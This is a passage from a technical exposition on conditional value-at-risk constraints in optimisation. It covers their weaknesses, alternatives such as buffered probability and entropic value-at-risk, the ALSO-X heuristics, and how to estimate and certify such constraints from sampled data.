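The problem is worse when the decision maker can choose the scale of the bet. Multiplying g by a positive number multiplies its CVaR by the same number, so if g satisfies CVaR_ε(g) ≤ 0, then 1,000g does too. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million, but the market prices insurance against it as if the probability were 200 in a million. Ignoring interest, an investor who sells $1 million of this insurance receives $200. At ε = 0.01, the event contributes $1 million × 0.000001/0.01 = $100 to the tail average, so the CVaR of the investor's loss is 100 − 200 = −$100, and the position satisfies the limit. If the investor sells $10 billion of insurance instead, CVaR falls to −$1 million, so the larger position counts as safer by this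 measure.

Sarykalin and colleagues expected a company's owner, who has to cover large losses, to prefer CVaR to VaR as a limit on traders, who at worst lose their jobs. Armstrong and Brigo (2019), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, study a trader who has limited liability and so cares about gains but not about the size of losses. They prove that under any CVaR limit, this trader can reach any expected gain if and only if the market contains a position that costs nothing, has CVaR of at most zero and sometimes pays off. The trader does this by buying more and more of that position.

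Whether such positions exist depends on the market. If returns are normal and ε = 0.01, they exist only if some portfolio has an expected return at least 2.665 standard deviations above the risk-free rate, which they consider unrealistic over a year or less. In the Black–Scholes model, where an investor can buy any payoff that depends on the share price, such positions should be expected at every ε. For real S&P 500 options, the result depended heavily on the probability model, and under some plausible fat-tailed models the limit failed even at very small ε. The proof assumes that the trader can buy unlimited quantities at a fixed price, so a cap on position size would also stop the trader.

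### Limiting the violations alone

To prevent the offset, one can apply CVaR to the positive part of the margin and require CVaR_ε(g₊) ≤ c. The slack no longer counts, and the first bound gives P(g ≥ m) ≤ εc/m for every m > c, whatever B is. The change to the optimisation problem is small. For a threshold t ≥ 0, the excess of g₊ over t is the same as the excess of g over t, and a negative t never does better than t = 0. So

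$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(g_+)=\min_{t\ge0}\Big\{t+\frac1\varepsilon E[(g-t)_+]\Big\},$$

which is the usual formula with a sign restriction on the threshold.

The limit c has to be positive, because CVaR_ε(g₊) = 0 forbids violations altogether. But a positive c allows a violation of size c in every outcome, so CVaR_ε(g₊) ≤ c doesn't guarantee the chance constraint. Imposing CVaR_ε(g) ≤ 0 and CVaR_ε(g₊) ≤ c together limits both the frequency and the size of violations. Both constraints are convex if g is convex in the decision.

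Koch-Medina, Munari and Šikić consider convex tests that ignore surplus and whose result does not change when all amounts are multiplied by a constant. They show that, apart from technical conditions, such a test must forbid default entirely in some set of scenarios and place no restriction on the others. A useful convex limit on violations therefore needs an extra number c, an amount in dollars, metres or whatever unit the margin uses.

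### Errors in the probabilities

CVaR is also the largest mean loss that can result from changing the probabilities within certain limits:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(L)=\max_q\Big\{E[qL]\;:\;0\le q\le\frac1\varepsilon,\ E[q]=1\Big\}.$$

Here q is the factor that multiplies each scenario's probability. In the twenty-loss example with ε = 0.2, each probability of 5% can rise to at most 25%. The mean loss is largest when the four worst scenarios get 25% each and the others get nothing, which gives 16 again. Royset illustrates this dual form with two people who always reach the same assessment. One trusts the probabilities but dislikes risk, so uses CVaR. The other is neutral towards risk but distrusts the probabilities, so calculates the largest mean loss over all the allowed changes to them.

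A CVaR limit thus also bounds the mean loss when the model understates the probability of bad outcomes. If CVaR is at most 25 at ε = 0.1, the true mean loss is at most 25 even if the model understates these probabilities by a factor of up to ten. For instance, if a loss of 2,500 has a modelled probability of 0.1% but a true probability of 1%, it contributes 25 to the true mean.

A CVaR limit does not protect against outcomes to which the model gives zero probability, including any catastrophe missing from a sample of scenarios, because multiplying zero by ten still gives zero. It also does not protect against errors in the loss itself. If the loss of 2,500 turns out to be 25,000, the mean in the example rises to 250. The guarantee also applies to the mean, not the frequency of violations. If CVaR_ε(g) ≤ 0 at ε = 0.05, a change of probabilities within the limits can raise the probability of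 a violation from 1% to 20%. The mean margin would still be at most zero, but the violation probability would be far above the 5% that the chance constraint allows.

The dual form also explains the insurance example. The probabilities implied by market prices are the real ones, each multiplied by some factor. If the factor is below 1/ε for every outcome, the market's probabilities are among the reweightings in the dual form, so CVaR is at least the mean loss under them. That mean is zero for a position that costs nothing, so no such position can have a negative CVaR. In the example, the factor was 200, which exceeded the 1/ε of 100. Armstrong and Brigo prove that in a market where every payoff is for sale, the dangerous positions exist exactly when the factor reaches 1/ε with positive probability.

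Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, extend the dual form to sequences of decisions, such as steering a robot across a grid when each move has a random result. They imagine an adversary who can multiply the probability of each transition between states, as long as the product of the factors along any path is at most 1/ε. The largest expected cost the adversary can cause equals the CVaR of the total cost. At ε = 0.1, the adversary could make one transition ten times as likely, or two transitions about 3.2 times as likely each, but couldn't apply a factor of ten at every step. Robust methods that limit each step separately allow the worst to happen at every step, and Chow and colleagues regard them as very conservative. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the dual form to train policies that tolerate errors in a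 learned model of their environment.

### Buffered probability of exceedance

Engineers are used to probabilities of failure, and a CVaR of −3 means little to many of them. Rockafellar and Royset proposed expressing the CVaR constraint as a probability. The buffered probability of exceedance at a limit z is the share of worst outcomes whose average equals z, whereas CVaR is the average over a fixed share. Mafusalov and Uryasev's *Buffered probability of exceedance* describes it as one minus the inverse of CVaR, with CVaR written as a function of the confidence level.

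For a limit below the largest possible loss, the formula is

$$\bar p_z(L)=\min_{a\ge0}E\big[(1+a(L-z))_+\big].$$

With a = 1/s and g = L − z, this is the hinge bound on the violation probability from the derivation of the CVaR constraint, at whichever scale makes it smallest. The buffered probability is at most ε exactly when some scale satisfies $E[(g+s)_+]\le\varepsilon s$, which is the same as CVaR_ε(g) ≤ 0. The two constraints are therefore equivalent. (When the loss can never exceed the limit, the buffered probability is zero by definition.)

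For the same twenty losses and a limit of 17, the smallest hinge bound is 18.2%, at s = 11. The worst 18.2% of outcomes consist of the losses of 40, 10 and 8 and about 64% of the scenario with a loss of 6, and their average is 17. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) divides this buffered probability into the probability of failure (the ordinary violation probability, here only 5%) and the probability of "near-failure" (here 13.2%). The term "near-failure" is loose, since it includes a loss of 6, far below the limit. If the largest loss rises from 40 to 44, the buffered probability reaches 20%, and any further increase violates the CVaR constraint at ε = 0.2.

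Rockafellar (2015), in *Convexity and Reliability in Engineering Optimization*, argues for the buffered version partly because the point at which a design "fails" is often somewhat arbitrary, so a designer should care whether violations are likely to be modest or catastrophic. He adds that a slight change in the design can make the ordinary probability jump if the margin is exactly zero with positive probability.

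The ratio of the buffered to the ordinary probability roughly indicates how severe violations are. For tight CVaR constraints, the earlier calculations give a ratio of about 2.7 for an exponential loss and 4 for a Pareto loss with γ = 2. But a low ratio doesn't prove that violations are small, because extra slack in the tail lowers the buffered probability even if the violations don't change. Constraining the buffered probability has the same offsetting problem as constraining CVaR, because the two constraints are the same. Minimising the buffered probability can lead to a different design from minimising CVaR, because it reduces the tail's probability while holding the tail average fixed, and minimising CVaR does the reverse.

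### What the cost must record

All of these bounds apply to the quantity the modeller defined as the loss. If that quantity doesn't increase with the harm, CVaR won't either.

The extreme case is a yes/no cost, equal to 1 if something goes wrong and 0 otherwise. If this has probability p, the worst ε of outcomes contain as many ones as possible, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(L)=\min\Big(1,\frac p\varepsilon\Big).$$

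A limit of c between 0 and 1 then requires p ≤ cε. At ε = 0.1 and c = 0.5, for example, the limit is a chance constraint with an allowed probability of 5%. A minor scrape and a fatal crash count the same. A limit of 1 or more has no effect, since the cost never exceeds 1. Adding up yes/no costs over time helps a little, but the total measures the number of unsafe moments, not their severity.

Clipping the cost is less obvious but can do similar damage. Suppose someone records min(L, 100) instead of L, perhaps to keep rare huge values from destabilising a calculation, and requires the CVaR of the recorded cost to be at most 25 at ε = 0.1. A loss of 2,500 can now have a probability of 2.5%, because the CVaR of the recorded cost is then 100 × 0.025/0.1 = 25. The true CVaR is 625. Without the clip, the same limit would allow this loss a probability of only 0.1%. If the clip is at K and the limit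 is c < K, the bound on P(L ≥ m) never falls below εc/K, however large m is. If K is at most c, the constraint does nothing. Dividing a shortfall by demand has a similar effect.

The opposite mistake is to record a quantity that grows more slowly than the harm. If the damage from a collision grows with the square of the speed, a CVaR limit on excess speed gives the fastest collisions too little weight. A limit on the damage itself is better, and it gives a stronger bound on extremes, as the next comparison shows.

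### Remedies for extreme losses

Someone who finds a 0.1% chance of losing 2,500 unacceptable can tighten the constraint in several ways. The table gives the upper bounds that each constraint places on the probability of a large loss when L is non-negative.

| Constraint | Loss of 250 or more | Loss of 2,500 or more |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR ≤ 25 at ε = 0.1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| CVaR ≤ 25 at ε = 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
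| CVaR ≤ 25 at ε = 0.1 and ≤ 100 at ε = 0.01 | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| CVaR of L² ≤ 25² at ε = 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Entropic value-at-risk ≤ 25 at ε = 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| CVaR ≤ 25 at ε = 0.1, no loss above 1,000 | 1% | 0 |

Reducing ε with c fixed lowers the bound in proportion, but raising c at the same time can undo this, since the bound on very large losses depends only on the product εc. For example, a limit of 25 at ε = 0.1 already implies a limit of 250 at ε = 0.01. As ε approaches zero, CVaR approaches the largest possible loss, which is infinite for a normal distribution. Long before then, there are too few data to estimate CVaR reliably. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, note that fewer observations contribute to the estimate as the tail shrinks. They fit a model from extreme value theory to the losses above a threshold, which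 makes better use of scarce data but depends on the model being right for such extreme losses.

**Several limits at once.** Earlier work on portfolios already allowed different CVaR limits for different tail fractions. Burzoni and colleagues develop this into a risk measure because CVaR can't distinguish between tails with the same average. They compare two normal losses, one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.125, the other with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Both have a CVaR of about 1.33 at ε = 0.01, although the second can lead to much larger losses. At ε = 0.0025, their CVaRs are about 1.39 and 1.55, so a limit there set 0.1 above the limit at ε = 0.01 allows the loss with mean 1 and rules out the loss with mean 0.

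They also applied a pair of limits to daily returns on the S&P 500 and NASDAQ indices from 1999 to mid-2020. The second limit made little difference most of the time, but it visibly raised the measured risk after the dot-com bubble, in the 2008 crisis and at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. They suggest that a regulator who adds limits on rarer events could relax the main one, to avoid penalising firms that are careful about extreme losses. *Risk measures based on target risk profiles* (2024) extends the approach to families of risk measures other than CVaR.

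An extra limit has an effect only if it is lower than the bound the existing limits imply. For example, by the bound on conditional means, a limit of 25 at ε = 0.1 already keeps CVaR at ε = 0.01 to at most 250, so a second limit of 300 at ε = 0.01 would be redundant. With any finite number of limits, the bound on P(L ≥ m) still falls only in proportion to 1/m.

Squaring L before applying CVaR gives large losses more than proportional weight and makes the bound fall with 1/m². The problem remains convex because the square of a non-negative convex function is convex. However, L² must then have a finite mean, which excludes Pareto losses with γ ≤ 2. Armstrong and Brigo recommend a related remedy for their trader, a limit on expected utility, where utility falls faster than in proportion to large losses. In a market with finitely many assets, this limit stops the trader unless it is possible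 to profit without any risk of loss.

**Entropic value-at-risk.** This risk measure replaces CVaR's hinge with an exponential:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\varepsilon(L)=\inf_{s>0}\ s\log\frac{E[e^{L/s}]}{\varepsilon}.$$

Requiring it to be at most zero for the margin g gives the Bernstein approximation. To see what it implies about size, suppose that it is at most c for a non-negative L, and take the minimising s. Then $E[e^{L/s}]\le\varepsilon e^{c/s}$. The left side is at least 1, so s is at most c/log(1/ε). Applying Markov's inequality to $e^{L/s}$ gives

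$$P(L\ge m)\le\varepsilon e^{-(m-c)/s}\le\varepsilon^{m/c}\qquad\text{for every } m>c .$$

(If the infimum occurs only in the limit as s goes to zero, L never exceeds c.) The bound is so strong because the measure, like the Bernstein approximation, rules out heavy tails. But in a finite sample the average of $e^{L/s}$ is always finite, so a heavy-tailed loss can appear to pass. A figure like 10⁻¹⁰⁰ therefore reflects the assumed distribution much more than the actual one. Slack weakens this guarantee too. If the entropic value-at-risk of g is at most zero and g ≥ −B, the bound is $\varepsilon^{(m+B)/B}$, which again approaches ε as B grows.

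A **hard cap** requires L ≤ K in every possible scenario. Unlike the other constraints, it sets a maximum loss in advance. If L is convex in the decision, the cap is a convex constraint, but it may be impossible to satisfy. For example, no finite cap holds for a normally distributed loss. The cap can instead be imposed only on a list of stress scenarios, which adds one inequality per scenario to the linear program but does not limit losses in other scenarios. Where the worst loss would be ruinous, it is often better to change the loss itself than the constraint, for instance with a fuse, a speed limiter or an insurance contract that covers everything above K.

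## Recovering performance lost to the stricter constraint

The CVaR constraint is too strict for someone who cares only about how often the limit is violated. Several procedures recover part or all of the lost performance. The proof that the CVaR constraint is safe no longer covers the decisions they produce, so they need a way to check a decision's violation probability. A check that uses data has its own errors. Here we assume that the probability is known or is defined over a fixed set of scenarios.

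### Raising the level

The simplest remedy is to average over a larger share of outcomes. CVaR falls as the level p rises, from the largest possible loss near p = 0 to the ordinary mean at p = 1. At some p in between, CVaR may equal VaR at level ε. Li and Wang named the ratio p/ε the probability equivalent level of VaR and ES, or PELVE (ES is expected shortfall, another name for CVaR). *Calibrating distribution models from PELVE* (Assa, Lin and Wang, 2022) lists its value for several distributions, which can be used to calculate the matching levels at ε = 0.05.

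| Loss | Ratio p/ε | Level p that matches VaR at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2 | 0.10 |
| Normal | about 2.5 | 0.125 |
| Exponential | e ≈ 2.72 | 0.136 |
| Pareto, γ = 3 | 3.375 | 0.169 |
| Pareto, γ = 2 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Pareto, γ = 1.1 | about 14 | 0.70 |

The Basel Committee's move from VaR at 0.01 to CVaR at 0.025 therefore barely changes the capital requirement for a normally distributed loss. Many financial losses have heavier tails and a higher ratio, so the move raises their capital requirement, as Assa and colleagues report from Li and Wang's data.

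For a single linear inequality with normal coefficients, raising the CVaR level to about 0.125 recovers all the lost performance, because the CVaR constraint then allows exactly the same decisions as the chance constraint at 0.05.

In general, though, CVaR at level p guarantees only that the violation probability is below p, so a constraint at 0.125 could allow violations almost 12.5% of the time. The actual probability depends on the tail, and the dangerous mistake is to assume a tail that is too heavy. The exponential and Pareto (γ = 2) investments from the earlier example show this. The chance constraint at ε = 0.05 allows one unit of either. The table gives the number of units that each CVaR constraint allows and the resulting violation probability.

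| CVaR level | Exponential investment | Pareto investment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.75 units, 1.8% | 0.50 units, 1.25% |
| 0.136 | 1.00 units, 5% | 0.82 units, 3.4% |
| 0.20 | 1.15 units, 7.4% | 1.00 units, 5% |

No single level suits both. Laudagé and Sass (2025), in *PELVE from a regulatory perspective*, study this problem for a regulator who wants to replace VaR with CVaR for many insurers at once. When all the insurers' distributions came from one family, most of their methods for choosing a common level gave similar results, and reserves hardly changed. When they replaced some light-tailed distributions with heavy-tailed ones, the choice of method mattered a great deal. The same problem arises when an optimiser compares decisions with different tails.

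In practice, one solves the problem at a trial level, checks the solution's violation probability, and raises or lowers the level accordingly. Nemirovski and Shapiro did much the same when they used 0.3 instead of 0.05 in the Bernstein formula. The violation probability does not necessarily rise with the level, so it is wise to keep the decision with the best objective value among those that pass the check.

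Sometimes no level makes CVaR match VaR. As Laudagé and Sass note, a match exists only if the mean loss is no higher than VaR. In the earlier surge example, where demand is 1 on ordinary days and 101 on the other 1% of days, VaR at 0.05 is 1 but the mean is 2, so even at level 1 the CVaR constraint requires twice the necessary capacity. In the example with x ≤ 1, x ≥ 2 and a limit that always holds, no decision satisfies the CVaR constraint at any level below 1, while at level 1 every decision does, including those that fail two times in three.

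### Rescaling the solution

In *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, Deo and Murthy solve the problem with CVaR at the original ε, then use a line search to move the solution along the ray through the origin until its violation probability reaches ε. This means shrinking every capacity by the same factor in a capacity problem, or enlarging every holding by the same factor in a portfolio problem, where smaller holdings are safer.

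The search needs no further optimisation. If capacities must cover several demands at once, for example, one can calculate for each scenario the smallest multiple of the CVaR solution that covers every demand. Sorting these multiples gives the best one overall, which is their VaR at level ε.

The method requires that any positive multiple of an allowed decision also be allowed. A fixed minimum capacity breaks this rule, as does a budget that the investor must spend in full. If the violation probability also changes continuously with the decision, and the assumptions of the scaling theorem hold, the new decision has a strictly lower cost than the CVaR solution. As ε goes to zero, the ratio of its cost to the best possible cost tends to 1 for both light and heavy tails.

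This follows from the scaling theorem, which shows that the CVaR solution approaches a multiple of the optimum. When tails are heavy, the solution found by splitting the risk budget among several limits doesn't approach such a multiple, so Deo and Murthy allow it as a starting point only for light tails.

If the CVaR solution has the wrong mix, rescaling can't correct it. Suppose an investor may hold only one of the two investments above, and a unit of the Pareto investment earns 1.1 while a unit of the exponential one earns 1. CVaR at 0.05 allows 0.75 units of the exponential investment, for a profit of 0.75, or 0.5 units of the Pareto investment, for a profit of 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55, so the investor picks the exponential one. The line search then raises the holding to 1 unit, for a profit of 1, but the best choice under the chance constraint is one unit of the Pareto investment, for a profit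 of 1.1. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that all the random quantities have equally heavy tails.

### Bisecting on the objective

ALSO-X can change the mix as well as the scale. It is named after Ahmed, Luedtke, Song and Xie, who proposed it in 2017 as a heuristic that came within 4% of the optimum on all their test problems. Jiang and Xie (2020) explained why it works so well in *ALSO-X and ALSO-X+*. For a cost-minimisation problem, the steps are as follows.

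1. Choose a target cost halfway between a lower bound and an upper bound on the best cost.
2. Among the decisions that cost no more than the target, find the one with the smallest expected violation, $E[g_+]$.
3. Check whether the violation probability of that decision is at most ε. If it is, the target becomes the new upper bound. If not, it becomes the new lower bound.
4. Repeat until the bounds are close together.

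With linear limits and a finite set of scenarios, step 2 is a linear program about the same size as the CVaR one. Minimising a sum of violations tends to make many of them exactly zero, which helps satisfy the chance constraint.

If the margins are convex in the decision and the allowed decisions form a convex set, ALSO-X never does worse than CVaR, apart from the tolerance at which the bisection stops. To see why, recall that a decision satisfies the CVaR constraint exactly when some s ≥ 0 gives

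$$E[(g+s)_+]-\varepsilon s\le 0 .$$

If the decision x* from step 2 fails the check, its violation probability is above ε. At x* and s = 0, the left side is the expected violation, which is positive. Along a straight line from there to any other decision within the target cost and any other value of s, the left side doesn't fall at first, for two reasons. The change of decision can't initially reduce the expected violation, because x* already minimises it. The increase in s adds its full amount in every violating scenario, which raises the expectation by more than ε times the increase and so outweighs the term −εs. Since the left side is convex along the line, it doesn't fall later either, and it stays positive. So if x* fails the check, no decision within the target cost satisfies the CVaR constraint, which means that ALSO-X succeeds at every target that CVaR can reach.

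It can also succeed where CVaR has no solution. In the example with x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2, suppose we minimize x subject to x ≥ 0. For any target up to 1, the expected violation is smallest at the target, where only x ≥ 2 is violated. Every such decision passes the check, so the bisection descends to the true optimum, x = 0. With a target of 1.5, however, every x from 1 to 1.5 has the same expected violation. A solver that returns 1.3 would fail the check and send the search in the wrong direction.

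### Exact cases and failures

If every violation has the same size, the expected violation is proportional to the violation probability, and ALSO-X finds the exact optimum. Jiang and Xie prove that it is also exact for a single linear constraint with normally distributed coefficients if all allowed decisions have the same mean margin or all have the same standard deviation. In the worst case, for problems where non-negative decisions must cover random requirements, the objective value can be as much as εN + 1 times the optimum when εN is a whole number. With N = 1,000 scenarios and ε = 0.05, that is a factor of 51.

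Ties in total shortfall are a common source of trouble for ALSO-X. One of their examples minimises x₁ + x₂ with both variables non-negative. Three equally likely scenarios require 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 1, 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 1, and the chance constraint allows one of them to fail. The best cost is 0.5, but ALSO-X stops at 2/3, the lowest cost at which all three requirements can hold, so it gains nothing over CVaR. At a target cost of 0.6, the decision (0.3, 0.3) falls short by 0.1 in each of two scenarios, while (0.4, 0.2) falls short by 0.2 in one. Both have the same total shortfall, but only the second satisfies the chance constraint.

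ALSO-X+ adds a repair step when a decision fails the check. It drops the ε share of scenarios with the largest violations, minimises the expected violation over the rest, and repeats both steps until that expected violation stops falling. In the example, it drops one of the two violated scenarios, moves from (0.3, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.2) and eventually reaches the optimum, though it isn't guaranteed to do so in general.

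ALSO-X can do worse than the CVaR constraint when decisions are discrete. Jiang and Xie give an example in which x must be 0 or 1 and larger values are better. One of four equally likely scenarios requires 49x ≥ 50, the other three require 101x ≤ 99, and ε = 0.5. Setting x = 0 violates only the first requirement, by 50, while x = 1 violates all four, by 1, 2, 2 and 2. CVaR at x = 0 is (50 − 99)/2 = −24.5, so the CVaR constraint correctly allows it. ALSO-X selects x = 1 because its expected violation is 1.75, compared with 12.5 for x = 0. But x = 1 fails the check at every target, so ALSO-X returns no solution. If x could take any value from 0 to 1, the expected violation would be smallest at x = 99/101, which violates only the first requirement.

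*ALSO-X#* (Jiang and Xie, 2023) fixes this by minimising the CVaR expression in step 2, with its threshold restricted to zero or below, and keeping the chance constraint as the check. If any decision within the target satisfies the CVaR constraint, the minimiser does too, and so passes the check. This argument doesn't rely on convexity, so ALSO-X# is never worse than CVaR even for discrete decisions, although step 2 may then be hard to solve. In the example, it correctly picks x = 0. It also does at least as well as ALSO-X whenever the minimiser of the expected violation is unique at each target.

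### Gains in tests

Jiang and Xie compared ALSO-X and ALSO-X+ with CVaR on three kinds of random problem, with 20, 40 or 100 variables, 400, 600 or 1,000 scenarios, and ε of 0.05 or 0.1. They averaged results over five instances of each size. The linear problem resembles packing a knapsack with items of uncertain weight. It maximises total value while keeping a randomly weighted sum at or below 100. The quadratic version squares the variables in that sum, and the covering problem minimises the cost of keeping a random sum at or above 40.

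| Problem | Improvement on CVaR, ALSO-X | Improvement on CVaR, ALSO-X+ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | about 4–8% | about 5–10% |
| Quadratic | 1.2–3.0% | 1.5–3.4% |
| Covering | 10–19% | 11–20% |

On the linear problem, ALSO-X took longer than CVaR but still finished within seconds on an ordinary personal computer. On the largest covering problems at ε = 0.05, CVaR took 0.3 seconds, ALSO-X about 6 and ALSO-X+ 45, so the last percentage point or so of improvement took most of the time. ALSO-X was faster on the quadratic problem, where it used a simple gradient method and CVaR used a general-purpose solver. With 100 variables, 1,000 scenarios and ε = 0.05, ALSO-X took 7 seconds and CVaR 170.

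These gains apply only to the sampled scenarios. A decision that uses the whole risk budget on the sample may well exceed it on new data. The slack in a CVaR solution gives some protection against this sampling error.

### Giving up convexity

Another approach is to replace the hinge bound on the violation probability with something closer to the true indicator. Hong, Yang and Zhang (2011) approximate the chance constraint with a difference of two convex functions. In the notation used for CVaR, the bound is

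$$P(g>0)\le \frac{E[(g+s)_+]-E[g_+]}{s}\qquad\text{for } s>0 .$$

A violating scenario now counts as 1, however large the violation. A scenario with slack of at least s counts as 0, and one with less slack counts as a fraction. In the twenty-loss example with a limit of 17, the hinge bound at s = 7 was 21.4%. Subtracting the second term lowers it to 5%, the true probability of violation.

The subtracted term makes the constraint nonconvex. The usual algorithm replaces that term with its tangent at the current decision, solves the resulting convex problem and repeats. A tangent never lies above a convex function, so each new decision still satisfies the bound, and its objective value is no higher than the previous one. If the algorithm starts from the CVaR solution, its result therefore can't be worse than that solution. From other starting points it may stop at a poor decision that no small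 change improves.

Jiang and Xie show such a failure for a related method, which applies the same idea to step 2 of ALSO-X. In the example with three requirements and a target of 0.5, the method stopped at (0.25, 0.25), which violates two of them. The repair step of ALSO-X+ found (0, 0.5), which violates only one.

Sigmoid approximations replace the indicator with a smooth S-shaped curve such as $1/(1+e^{-g/\tau})$, which steepens as τ shrinks. Standard nonlinear solvers can use the curve's gradient, which helps when the margin is already nonconvex. This particular curve isn't safe, because it counts a violation just above zero as only half a violation. It is also nearly flat far from zero, so its gradient gives little guidance to a solver that starts with large violations.

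With a finite sample, a mixed-integer program can impose the chance constraint exactly. It uses a variable $z_k$ that equals 1 if scenario k may fail and 0 if it may not:

$$g(x,\xi_k)\le Mz_k,\qquad z_k\in\{0,1\},\qquad \sum_{k=1}^N z_k\le \varepsilon N .$$

The constant M must be at least as large as any violation that might occur at the optimum, but an M that is much too large slows the search. Solvers begin by letting $z_k$ take fractional values, and with M = 1,000 a violation of 10 then uses only a hundredth of a scenario's allowance, so the relaxed problem is almost unconstrained. Jiang and Xie allowed an hour per problem and found that this method often failed to beat ALSO-X+, especially with many variables. Even an unfinished run is useful because the solver reports a lower bound on the best cost. If the cost of the CVaR solution is within 2% of that bound, a better solution can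 reduce it by at most about 2%.

### The effect on the size of violations

In the surge example, large violations grow as performance improves. Raising the CVaR level from 0.05 to 0.125 lowers the capacity from 21 to 9 and increases the shortfall on a surge day from 80 to 92. The line search, ALSO-X and the mixed-integer program all reduce the capacity to 1, with a shortfall of 100. The violation probability is 1% throughout, so checking the frequency of violations does not reveal the larger shortfalls.

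ALSO-X retains some control over the size of violations because it picks the decision with the smallest expected violation at any given cost. The repair step in ALSO-X+ loses part of this control because it ignores the dropped scenarios. In the example with three requirements, moving from (0.3, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.2) removes one shortfall of 0.1 but doubles the other. The mixed-integer program treats all violations up to M alike. A planner could limit violations by setting M to the largest one tolerable in any sampled scenario, which also tends to speed up the search.

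A separate limit on CVaR_ε(g₊), the average violation in the tail with slack counted as zero, offers similar control without a hard cap. Because this limit is convex, ALSO-X can include it in step 2, and the guarantee against doing worse than CVaR still holds if the CVaR problem includes the same limit. A line search would check the limit at each point along the ray. In the surge example, a limit of 18 at ε = 0.05 gives a capacity of 11, about half what the original CVaR constraint requires, with a shortfall of 90 on surge days.

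## Estimating and certifying the constraint from data

A decision that meets a CVaR limit on a sample of scenarios may still break it under the true distribution, for two reasons. First, few sample points fall in the tail. With 1,000 scenarios and ε = 0.01, only the ten worst enter the average. Second, the optimiser selects decisions that do well on those few points, so it tends to favour ones whose bad outcomes happen to be missing from the sample.

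Suppose an investor must pick one of 100 investments, each of which loses 100 with probability 1% and nothing otherwise. At ε = 0.05, each has a CVaR of 0.01 × 100/0.05 = 20, which exceeds the investor's limit of 10. The investor doesn't know the probabilities and estimates each CVaR from 100 independent scenarios. An investment with at least one loss in the sample has an estimated CVaR of at least 20 and fails. But each investment has a 37% chance of showing no loss, so about 37 of them wrongly pass.

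Pagnoncelli, Ahmed and Shapiro got the same result in *Computational study of a chance constrained portfolio selection problem*. They chose among ten US shares, with at most a 10% chance of a return below a target, using samples of 30 to 200 scenarios. When they allowed violations in 10% of the sample, almost every portfolio had a true violation probability above 10%. Allowing only 5% in the sample gave many portfolios that met the true limit. With normally distributed returns, over 70% of those came within 0.2% of the best expected value. But that value was 1.0043 per dollar invested, so a 0.2% shortfall is almost half of the profit.

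### The error of the estimate

The usual estimate of CVaR is the average of the worst εN of N sampled losses. Even for a fixed decision, this estimate is too low on average, because it is the minimum over t of the sampled version of F(t), the expression in the minimisation formula. At any fixed t the sampled version is correct on average, but the average of a minimum is at most the minimum of the averages. For an exponential loss with mean 1 and ε = 0.05, the true CVaR is 4.00, while the estimate averages 3.60 with 20 scenarios, 3.90 with 100 and 3.99 with 1,000. Minimising over the decision as well lowers the estimate further.

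Random error is usually larger than this bias. Let Y be the amount by which a loss in the tail exceeds VaR. In large samples the variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)+(1-\varepsilon)\,(E[Y])^2}{\varepsilon N}.$$

The effective sample size is therefore εN, the number of points in the tail. The table gives the resulting standard error for 1,000 scenarios as a percentage of the true CVaR.

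| Loss | ε = 0.05 (50 tail points) | ε = 0.01 (10 tail points) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0 | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| Exponential | 4.9% | 8.0% |
| Pareto, γ = 3 | 9.4% | 21% |

For a Pareto loss with γ ≤ 2, the variance of Y is infinite and the formula does not apply. With γ between 1 and 2, the error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-(1-1/\gamma)}$, so at γ = 1.5 halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four times as much.

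Finite-sample guarantees need assumptions about the tail. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) gives a guarantee for unbounded losses, but its bound contains a parameter that limits how heavy the tail can be. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) also covers heavy tails. It assumes a bound on some moment of the loss, such as E[L²] ≤ B, and uses an estimate that cuts off the largest values so that a single huge loss can't dominate the average. If the loss is non-negative and E[L²] ≤ B, cutting off values above K lowers CVaR by at most B/(εK). However, B can't be confirmed from the sample, which may not include the losses that would violate the bound.

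### What fresh trials can certify

A violation probability is much easier to certify. Pagnoncelli and colleagues recommend checking a decision on a new sample, independent of the one that produced it. This sample can be very large, since nobody has to optimise over it. If k of n fresh trials break the limit, the exact 95% upper bound is the largest probability p at which k or fewer violations would still occur at least 5% of the time. With no violations this means $(1-p)^n=0.05$. Since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.0495, 299 clean trials show with 95% confidence that the violation probability is below 1%. The trials must be independent, but the loss can have any distribution. If one violation is to be acceptable the test needs 473 trials, and for two it needs 628. (The usual normal approximation is useless here, because with no violations it gives an upper bound of zero.)

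A decision that satisfies the chance constraint can easily fail such a test. If its true violation probability is 0.5%, it gets through 299 trials without a violation only 22% of the time. With 2,000 trials the test can allow 12 violations, and the same decision passes about 79% of the time. A CVaR solution is also more likely to pass than one that uses the full risk limit, because its violation probability is typically below ε. For example, an exponential loss exactly at its CVaR limit for ε = 0.01 has a violation probability of 0.37% and passes the 299-trial test 33% of the time, while a decision with a violation probability of 1% passes 5% of the time. Testing one decision after another until something passes invalidates the confidence level. With ten candidates, each needs 528 trials without a violation to keep the total chance of a false pass within 5%.

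For convex problems, a theorem by Campi and Garatti also gives a guarantee that needs no fresh data. If the decision is optimized with the limit imposed in each of N scenarios, the theorem bounds the chance that its violation probability exceeds the allowed level ε. With ten assets and ε = 0.1, 183 scenarios are enough for 99% confidence. A sampled CVaR constraint with εN ≤ 1 also requires the limit to hold in every scenario, so the theorem covers it too. In their test, Pagnoncelli and colleagues found that far fewer scenarios often sufficed and that the resulting portfolios had poor returns. More data made the returns worse because each new scenario added another condition.

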